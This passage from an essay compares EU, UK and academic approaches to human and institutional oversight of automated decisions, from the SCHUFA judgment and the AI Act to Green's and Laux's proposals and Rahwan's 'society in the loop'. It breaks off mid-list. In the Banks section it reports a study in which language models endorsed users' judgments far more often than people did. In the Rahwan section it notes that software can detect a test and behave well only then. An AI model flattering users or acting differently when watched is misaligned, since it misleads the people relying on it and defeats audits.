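One organisation may also run the computer while another employs the reviewer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told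 her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU examined each condition of Article 22 in turn.

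1. *Was there a decision?* The regulation doesn't define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. *Was it solely automated?* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers had produced the score by profiling.
3. *Did it affect her significantly?* The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so it did.

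A score therefore counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

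The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. Germany had a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough to qualify as an exception, because it regulated the use of scores, not their production. The case went back to the Wiesbaden court to settle that point, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

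Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as requiring that human involvement be able to influence the outcome. That reading is consistent with the result, but the court set no test for a bank's reviewers. It avoided the issue by treating the score itself as an earlier decision, in which no human had taken part.

It also did not put a number on "strongly". Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's usual threshold. If the bank refuses 196 of them, it is almost certainly drawing strongly on the score. If it reads their bank statements and refuses 120, the answer is less clear. Agreement alone doesn't prove reliance, because a careful reviewer would often agree with a good score. A better test would be to have staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score, then compare the results with decisions made with it. The uncertainty is also a problem for the scoring company,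 because the legal status of its product depends on how its customers use it.

In 2025 the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The court ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the organisation claims that this information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or a court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

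### Article 14: who must make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess claims for benefits, whether or not a human makes the final decision. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a points formula like Poland's might fall outside it.

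The duties fall on two organisations. The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It also chooses the oversight measures, and either builds them in or leaves them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. *Article 26*, published online by the European Commission, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

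The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

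Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act never requires overseers to have enough time, though a court might treat time as part of the "necessary support". They also think providers do too much of the design work. A company that sells software for sorting job applications may not know that a hospital using it receives 900 applications on a Monday morning. If the software displays its ranking first, the hospital can't easily have staff form their own view of the applicants before seeing it. Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to plan oversight together before the system is first used, which the Act does not require.

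Even with good planning, a regulator would have trouble checking compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes a lack of clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

Article 14 has one rule that is easy to check. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It matters that they do this separately. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they work independently, 16% get past both, compared with 40% for one person alone. If the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays at 40%.

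But the two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or deportation.

### When the duties apply

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set new dates for both Article 14 and Article 26:

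| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model, so a bank could install a scoring system in 2029 without Article 14 applying if the developer had first sold that model before the relevant date and had not significantly changed its design since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

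The regulation left the text of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "support the development" of that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 22 has been in force throughout, although it too has been under revision. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would have made automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, called it a move away from the general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi later welcomed a draft compromise among member states that left the change out. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the governments agreed their position on the wider package on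 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the ban still stands.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act thus puts into statute the EU regulators' guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, so a clerk who routinely clicks "approve" without reviewing the cases should not count.

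But failing the test has much milder consequences than in the EU. A British organisation may generally let a computer make significant decisions alone if it informs people, hears their objections, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. A ban close to the old one remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

| | What brings a decision or system under the rule | Starting point | What the affected person can demand under it |
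|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Banned, with three exceptions | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest |
| UK, 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Allowed with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | The same |
| EU, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system, whatever the human's role | Allowed if people can oversee it effectively | Nothing directly |

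The British Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. This could make the law clearer for businesses, but a government could also use the power to declare that a weak form of review is good enough.

### The case against a general right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that a general right to a human decision is a mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers the possible grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. Accuracy doesn't, because machines are sometimes more accurate than people. Nor does people's wish to take part and hear reasons, since an agency can let them submit evidence to an automated process, and human officials often give poor reasons or none. The objection that machines sort people into groups applies to officials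 too. Harm to society at large may justify limits on particular systems, but not a right for everyone to have a human decide.

He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would incorporate concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default will default. An outsider can check this from records, while a human reviewer's reasoning is hard for anyone to check.

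Calibration in this narrow sense would give an individual very little. If 100 of 1,000 applicants will default, a model that gives each applicant a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the lender distinguish those who will default from those who won't. The right Huq describes is wider than the statistical term, but the woman in the hospital example could still lose her loan because of a model that passed every statistical test.

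Another reply to Huq comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), where Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A computer can't become a defendant as a juror could. The argument works well for criminal trials but less well for a parking fine or a phone contract. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to challenge AI decisions. That right could be justified even if Huq is correct about who should make the first decision.

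That seems the most defensible version, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose a machine errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overturns less than about 1.2% of the machine's correct decisions. But if the people who contest decisions are mostly those with something the machine missed, so that 20% of contested decisions are wrong, the same reviewer can overturn almost 15% of the correct ones and still reduce errors. Huq's accuracy argument is therefore much stronger against routine human review than against review on request.

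Review on request helps only the people who ask for it. Those who don't know that a computer made the decision, or who can't spare a day to argue, get no benefit, and they may be the people the system treats worst. Article 26 of the AI Act helps a little by requiring deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them.

### What authority the reviewer gets

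All these laws give a reviewer authority over a single case, and that authority generally comes from the organisation whose system is under review. Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides how to use the data, so a rejected loan applicant may well end up appealing to an employee of the bank that rejected them. That employee may be fair and can approve the loan, but Article 22 gives them no right to lower the threshold the applicant failed to meet, and they may have to justify each exception to a manager.

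The AI Act requires outside authorisation for some police uses of biometric identification. For example, police who want to use a high-risk system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must ask beforehand or within 48 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. The requirement does not cover the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts about the offence.

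The exceptions to Article 22 are also about authority. A computer may decide alone if the contract requires it, a legislature has authorised it, or the person has agreed. Consent is a weak basis if every local lender uses the same score. A legislature has a better claim to decide for everyone, but the CJEU held that national law can't authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles, and that any law authorising automated decisions must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

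Poland's scheme shows that such a right could leave the overall split of jobseekers between profiles unchanged. Suppose every jobseeker in the third profile had been entitled to a hearing, and 5,000 of them had persuaded a clerk to move them to the second. A ministry that wanted to keep its 20–60–20 split could have shifted the cut-off and put another 5,000 people into the third profile. Even if every hearing had been fair, no clerk would have had the authority to change the split.

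## The view that institutions must carry oversight

Only officials in Poland's labour ministry could change the split. On the institutional view, the main safeguards belong at this level. An organisation should have to show that a system is fit to use and that its staff can really check it, and outsiders should be able to challenge that evidence. A reviewer can still help, but only as one safeguard among several. Melanie Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a new commentary on the AI Act, argues that having a human in the loop does not justify relaxing the other safeguards (podcast described in Leiden University, 2026).

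Policymakers still tend to look first to the human reviewer for oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States, in both White House policy and state legislation.

### Forty-one policies

Green bases his case against this habit on 41 policy documents from around the world. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic papers and news stories. He also collected manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of risk score in the United States. One kind predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The other, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses, helps social workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. He kept the documents that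 discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm, and sorted them by the principle each one emphasised:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself. All are laws or bills, and Article 22 of the GDPR is the best known. Twelve explicitly let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen insist on human discretion. Canada's rules for federal agencies, for example, require a human to make the final decision if its likely impact is high.
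- Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They suggest that the reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of leaning on its advice.

Green did not draw a random sample, so these numbers describe only the documents he found and can't be generalized to the world's laws. Ten of the fourteen documents about discretion concern the American risk scores. The vendors and agencies behind those scores had an obvious reason to stress that judges and social workers were free to ignore the scores.

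Green's first finding is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't cover most of the controversial systems, because a person already makes the final decision. Policies that give people discretion let them overrule the algorithm, but in most of the research Green reviews, they overrule it in the wrong cases. Policies on meaningful oversight require that people have the power to overrule the algorithm, which judges and officials mostly have already, and that they think independently, which training improves only somewhat. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, yet they then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

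That last argument is weaker when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks, and a case from Michigan suggests that reviewers can make a large difference. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody replied, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit later found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when there was a reviewer. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap makes it hard to believe that reviewers achieve nothing.

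Even so, the Michigan case supports institutional oversight more than it supports human reviewers. No responsible agency would knowingly approve a procedure that falsely accused 44 people out of every 100. Yet when the state settled a lawsuit over the program, it promised to involve a human in every fraud determination, which was roughly the procedure that had produced those false accusations.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

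Green also finds that requiring a reviewer makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and harder to hold its owners to account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular. The score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

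Austria's employment service, which has a profiling algorithm much like Poland's, praised the algorithm as objective and precise. When people objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that a human would review. An agency that describes its algorithm in both ways can take credit for it when things go well and blame the staff when they don't.

Something similar happened in Detroit after police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for its use. Green concludes that the police should not use facial recognition at all. A weaker conclusion is possible, since software with that error rate could still provide leads,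 as an anonymous tip line does. But the chief would then have needed evidence, before buying the software, that detectives would treat its matches as tips.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not resolve an objection to a system's purpose. Better review would make such a system harder to oppose. For example, if Polish clerks had caught every misclassified jobseeker, profiling would have looked more respectable.

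### Justification before adoption

Green's remedy has two stages, and both come before an agency uses the algorithm. Suppose an agency decides 50,000 disability benefit claims a year and wants software to recommend whether to grant each one.

In the first stage the agency writes a report to justify its plan. It must begin by checking whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that no amount of accuracy or oversight could make it acceptable. If not, it considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. To deserve trust, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests on this particular task, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection. The standard rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations like this:

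| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide; the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Before relying on people and software to work together, the agency also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public to find out where the collaboration fails, then testing caseworkers. After adoption, the agency should keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff overrule the software more often for one racial group than another.

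The Polish scheme would probably have failed at this stage. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, which takes a lot of discretion, and the ministry kept the formula secret. According to Green's table, the clerks should have decided alone.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must first publish a report on the technology's uses and effects. The city council then discusses the report at an open meeting and votes on it. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must justify the final version in light of them. This is much weaker than a council vote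 because the agency makes the final decision, although a court may review it.

*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) accepts much of Green's first finding but draws almost the opposite lesson. It argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore AI advice just when it would help them most. It concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI. The two positions overlap, since Green also lets a trustworthy algorithm decide alone when little discretion is needed. But before a benefits agency makes such a commitment, somebody has to establish that the AI is better than the agency's caseworkers at the task, and Green wants an institution to do that work and publish it.

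### Shaping a decision and correcting it

Green concentrates on the time before adoption. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, also favours institutional design but looks more closely at the people who do the overseeing once a system is running. He divides them by whether they can influence the system's initial decision:

- *First-degree* overseers can. Without them the decision might have been different. A doctor who chooses a treatment after seeing an AI's suggestion is one, and so is a judge who reads a risk score before passing sentence.
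- *Second-degree* overseers can only correct a decision once it exists. They include auditors, appeal panels and anyone who reviews an automated refusal at the applicant's request.

Software developers are hard to classify as overseers. Whoever sets the score above which a bank blocks a card payment influences every later payment, although no person looks at any of them. Laux would give developers oversight duties case by case, especially when a system keeps changing after its release and the organisation using it could not oversee it properly on its own. In Poland, the clerks were first-degree overseers, at least on paper, and the state auditors were second-degree overseers. The officials who set the cut-offs are as hard to classify as developers.

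The timing of oversight may matter more to the person affected than its label. An appeal panel that reverses a refusal within three days, before a payment is due, does nearly as much good as a caseworker who makes the right decision at the start. If the panel takes eight months, the claimant may have lost their home by then.

Both kinds of overseer can fail because they lack the skill or because they have the wrong incentives. A caseworker may be bored, or too rushed to form a view of their own. An auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Laux's answer is to design the institution as if its overseers could not be trusted. He takes this idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy precisely because it has distrust built in, through elections, courts and limits on power. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve features of democracy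 into six principles. At the benefits agency, they might work as follows:

- *Justification*: The agency produces evidence that its caseworkers can oversee the software under real working conditions. If it expects them to finish 40 claims a day, it tests them at that pace.
- *Periodical mandates*: Outside auditors serve fixed terms and then make way for others, so they have less reason to please the agency.
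- *Collective decisions*: A panel hears difficult appeals, in case one member is careless or corrupt.
- *Limited competence of institutions*, where "competence" has its legal sense of powers: The unit that audits the software does not also buy it, and another body can check the auditors.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: Claimants can appeal and go to court, and overseers may be liable if they are negligent.
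- *Transparency*: The agency tells claimants whether a person really took part, publishes how well its overseers did in tests, and discloses any AI that the overseers use themselves.

### Where the principles collide

Rotation makes auditors more independent but less expert. Suppose an auditor needs a year to learn how the software, the benefit rules and the caseworkers' habits fit together. The auditor would spend half of a two-year term learning, but only a sixth of a six-year term. The longer term, however, gives the auditor and the agency time to become comfortable with each other. Laux suggests some rotation along with a minimum standard of expertise. If the agency can afford two auditors, it could also stagger their terms so that one of them always knows the system.

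Laux points out that a panel of two is too small to gain much from pooling its judgments, and criticises the AI Act's two-person rule for face matching for this reason. If each member of an appeal panel is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, three members voting by majority are right about 90% of the time. Two members agree on the right answer 64% of the time, agree on the wrong one 4% of the time, and disagree the remaining 32%. His criticism is fair for appeals, which must be decided for one side or the other. It seems less fair for face matching, where a disagreement means that the police may not act on the match. Groups can also amplify a mistake that most of their members share.

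Splitting up powers can take decisions away from the people who understand them best. To avoid this, Laux wants several oversight bodies with similar technical skill, and thinks competition between them could help, much as Airbus and Boeing developed rival approaches to automation. This fits badly with his worry about auditors who want repeat business, because an agency choosing an auditor may prefer a lenient one, whereas an airline has good reason to avoid an aircraft that crashes.

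Liability can also backfire. A caseworker who could be sued for a bad decision might follow the software every time, because "the computer recommended it" is easier to defend than a personal judgment. Polish clerks already behaved somewhat like this because they feared their supervisors.

The principle of justification may pose the hardest problem, because showing that oversight works requires a standard of success. Agreeing on what counts as a fair distribution of benefits is much harder than agreeing that a medical device should kill fewer people, and Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about questions of fairness. He also expects his principles to address bad incentives more reliably than lack of skill.

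### What the reviewer is for

An agency can't test whether its caseworkers do their job until it has decided what the job is. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely do this. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after Fitts-style lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something, add a person who is good at it, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. They identify nine roles that the person might have, which at a benefits agency could look like this:

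| Role | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Changes results that are mistaken, biased or wrong for an unusual claimant |
| Resilience | Takes over, or stops the system, when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person and not a data record |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the agency has done something about the risks |
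| Friction | Slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that the software might otherwise replace |
| Interface | Helps the claimant deal with the software |

These roles need different powers. To correct errors, the caseworker must be able to change the result. To explain a refusal honestly, they must know why the software recommended it, but they don't need the power to change it. If the agency only wants somebody to blame, the caseworker needs no power at all. One person often has several roles, and these can conflict. Crootof and colleagues note that an agency might accept worse decisions for the sake of dignity, which they consider debatable, or to have somebody to blame, which they consider probably wrong.

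They want legislators to state which role the human is meant to play, or to require designers to state it, rewarding honest answers with lighter supervision and punishing misleading ones with fines. This would be particularly useful when a profession defends its jobs by arguing that people are needed to catch errors. A better algorithm may be a cheaper way to catch them, and if the real purpose is to protect jobs, the public can debate that openly.

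Stating the role doesn't guarantee that anyone can perform it, and testing each caseworker alone may miss part of the reason. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that expertise develops between people, so a caseworker's ability to oversee software depends on relationships with colleagues, with the software's developers and with the people whose claims they decide. A score that looks certain or a fluent summary may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague about a strange case, and over time everyone in the office learns less. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. That study was not about professionals who oversee risk scores, so applying it to a benefits office is a guess, though one worth testing. If the agency ran Green's experiment in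 an office where staff talk over their cases and then had everyone work alone at home, the results might no longer hold.

Banks also wants developers to study how an office works instead of just interviewing its experts. In return, caseworkers can help collect and correct data, and point out where the software conflicts with their profession's values. In Poland, some clerks adjusted jobseekers' answers to influence the formula's result. A developer who watched them work could have treated this as a sign that something was wrong with the formula.

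The legal scholar Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), argues that research wrongly treats human oversight as one general thing. He distinguishes laws that require the overseer to be a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain. Plausible examples are a caseworker who must sign every refusal, a safety driver in a self-driving test car, and a contractor who labels images. Each has a different relationship with the organisation that controls the system and sets its purpose.

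Goldenfein mainly argues that organisations use human oversight as a management tool to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability. This is a problem for the institutional view because, if managers arrange reviewers to suit the organisation, they may do the same with audits and justification reports.

### Can institutions become rubber stamps too?

Aviation has unusually strict institutional oversight, but it did not prevent the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. As Crootof and colleagues recount, Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system, and the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. The regulator had ample authority but depended on the company for information, much as a person reviewing a computer's output depends on the computer.

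Organisations can also be poor judges of themselves. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had moved between stations without the crew realising. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. However, after surveying its crews, it later decided to replace the touch screens with a physical wheel and throttles.

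So an approval board can also become a rubber stamp, but it still has some advantages over a caseworker. It makes one decision about the software instead of 50,000 decisions about claims, so it can spend weeks on that decision. It can demand a different cut-off or reject the system. If it publishes its reasons, a court, an auditor or a journalist can find the weak points in them.

A government could test whether a board uses these advantages by mixing a few deliberately flawed reports in with the real ones and counting how many the board catches. Counting refusals would not show this, for the same reason that the clerks' low override rate proved little. A board may refuse few proposals because agencies drop weak ones before submitting them.

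### What it costs

Suppose the agency's caseworkers get 10% of claims wrong and it hopes the software will help them cut this to 8%. The agency would need about 3,200 claims decided with the software and a separate 3,200 decided without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual statistical threshold. If experts take an hour to establish the right answer to each claim, that is 6,400 hours of work, or about four people for a year. Detecting an improvement from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 claims in each group.

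For an agency with 50,000 claims a year, the larger trial takes less than eight minutes of expert time per claim in the first year. A town that handles 2,000 claims a year would need more than three years' worth of claims to run it. Small offices could rely on a shared trial, but Green notes that how staff respond to an algorithm depends on local details, so a result from one office may not hold in another.

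If the software would reduce errors from 10% to 8%, spending a year testing it would also mean 1,000 wrong decisions that the agency could have avoided. Green's rules require evidence that the new system works but not that the old one does, even though caseworkers without software may be slow, inconsistent or prejudiced. The usual defence of this difference is that software can repeat one mistake across a whole country before anyone notices, as MiDAS did across Michigan. A sensible compromise might be to run the trial on live claims, with a person free to reverse any refusal before it takes effect.

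Crootof and colleagues admit that their examples of successful regulation come from industries where failures kill people. American railway rules, for instance, require designers of automatic train-stopping systems to consider how much information an operator can process. Such detailed regulation is expensive, and they accept that it may be less justified when nobody's life is at risk. That is a good reason not to regulate a library's book recommendations this closely, but disability benefits are a harder case, because losing them can endanger someone's health.

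### Private firms

Green wrote about governments, but many of the documents he surveyed also cover companies, and he thinks much of his criticism applies to them. Reviewers at a bank are also prone to automation bias. American legislators have nevertheless proposed human involvement as a safeguard for businesses too. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, some bills bar businesses from "solely relying" on AI, some require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others require businesses to "preserve the use of in-person assistance". The bills often leave unclear whether the worker must be there from the start or only when a customer asks. A company could probably meet any of these requirements without checking whether the worker catches mistakes.

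The first stage of Green's remedy would transfer to companies fairly easily. A regulator could require a bank to justify its scoring system in writing and to test its reviewers. The second stage is harder, because a bank has shareholders and customers but no electorate. Customers of a music service can do without a vote because they can go elsewhere, unlike people who depend on a benefits agency. But the option to leave, like consent, doesn't protect borrowers where every local lender uses the same score.

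Some companies have built oversight institutions. At Meta, human moderators judge posts that the company's software can't settle, and an Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that a partly automated system had removed. Laux considers this kind of appeal a valuable extra layer of oversight. But Meta created the board and pays for it through a trust. Meta agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board's recommendations on general policy are only advice.

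## The view that the public must authorise AI decisions, and the case against it

On the public-authorisation view, the people who live under a system of decisions must have authorised it, either directly or through representatives. By this standard, Facebook's Oversight Board is defective however well it decides its cases, because it answers to no electorate. Facebook had earlier let its users vote on policy changes. Under rules from 2009, a vote was binding only if 30% of active users took part. Turnout never came close, and the company dropped the scheme in 2012.

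### Government as steering

The idea of putting a society into a control loop is older than the debate about AI. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed studying governments less as holders of power and more as steering systems, which take in information, compare it with their goals and correct their course. He borrowed four quantities from engineering: *load* is how far and how fast the situation is changing, *lag* is the delay between information and response, *gain* is the size of the response, and *lead* is how far ahead the government predicts. A finance ministry that notices a recession six months late and takes another year to increase spending may boost an economy that has already recovered, just as a pilot who corrects too late can make the aircraft's next swing larger.

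Unlike a thermostat, a government can also change its goals because of what it learns. Deutsch described power as "the ability to afford not to learn". Poland's labour ministry had power in this sense, because it kept profiling the unemployed after many job centres had called the profiles useless.

Chile's government tried to put similar ideas into practice between 1971 and 1973 with Cybersyn, a system designed by the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Nationalised factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago. When the software detected an unusual change, it alerted the factory's managers first, and the warning went to a higher level only if they failed to fix the problem in time. Beer wanted workers to help model their own factories, but engineers did most of that work, according to Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). The military coup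 of September 1973 ended the project. The generals had no interest in Cybersyn, but its telex lines and software would have worked just as well under an unelected government.

### Society in the loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* summarises its proposal as a human in the loop plus a social contract. A social contract, in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, is an agreement, real or imagined, that makes a government's power over people rightful.

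Rahwan adds the contract because a single overseer is enough only when everybody wants the same thing, as they do on an aircraft. When an algorithm drives millions of cars, people's interests can conflict. Suppose a change to its braking would save 30 pedestrians a year and kill ten passengers. Deaths would fall by 20, but the people who buy the cars would bear the extra risk, and the manufacturer wants to keep them as customers. A safety driver can't resolve this conflict by watching one car more closely.

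Society would therefore have to agree on trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security, and on who benefits and who loses. Rahwan and his co-authors built a survey tool to find out what people want. It asks what a driverless car should do when every option harms somebody, and has collected over 30 million answers. He points to mathematical methods for combining conflicting preferences into one rule, and to a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben that the car should choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Leben reasons that people would pick this rule if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian.

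Somebody also has to check that the algorithm keeps to the agreement. Auditors could send made-up job applications through a hiring system and compare the results. Rahwan thinks they would learn more this way than from reading the source code, since discrimination often arises from the interaction of code and data. But software can detect a test and behave well only then, as it did in Volkswagen's diesel cars, so he wants the checks to continue in ordinary use. This whole process is much slower than an operator's loop, and Rahwan compares it to public feedback on legislation.

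Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object that such a scheme treats the public as a set of preferences to add up. They think people should be able to speak about a system that affects them, and to see that its makers are willing to consider their needs, even if this doesn't improve the results. Otherwise the makers are not treating them as equals. In one experiment they cite, groups could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods between their members. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, yet having the option made people judge the process significantly fairer. This is evidence about perceived legitimacy, and Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another possible explanation, that people had found the algorithm's division hard to beat.

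Saetra et al. (2022) make a similar complaint in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* about a project called "Democratic AI". Its researchers used machine learning to find which rule for sharing out money most players of an investment game would vote for. People were in that loop, and the majority got the rule it wanted. Saetra et al. argue that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. The players could not, for example, form an opposition or vote to play a different game.

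### Where the analogy breaks down

The parts of a control loop do have rough counterparts in politics. For software that helps to decide benefit claims, they might look like this:

| Part of the loop | Counterpart | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The acceptable number of wrong refusals and wrong payments | Parliament, or officials if parliament leaves it open |
| Measurement | Statistics, audits, complaints, news reports | Mostly the agency itself |
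| Correction | A new formula, a new law, a new minister | Officials, legislators, voters |
| Delay | Months for an audit, years for an election | Partly the constitution |

The table helps identify weak points. If the agency decides 50,000 claims a year and elections come every four years, it can decide 200,000 claims before voters can respond, and they will also be voting on taxes, schools and everything else.

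But a thermostat always has a setting, and a society may not. Suppose voters can keep the benefits software, pay to fix it or scrap it, and they fall into three equal groups:

- One group would rather keep it than fix it, and fix it than scrap it.
- Another would rather fix it than scrap it, and scrap it than keep it.
- The last would rather scrap it than keep it, and keep it than pay for repairs.

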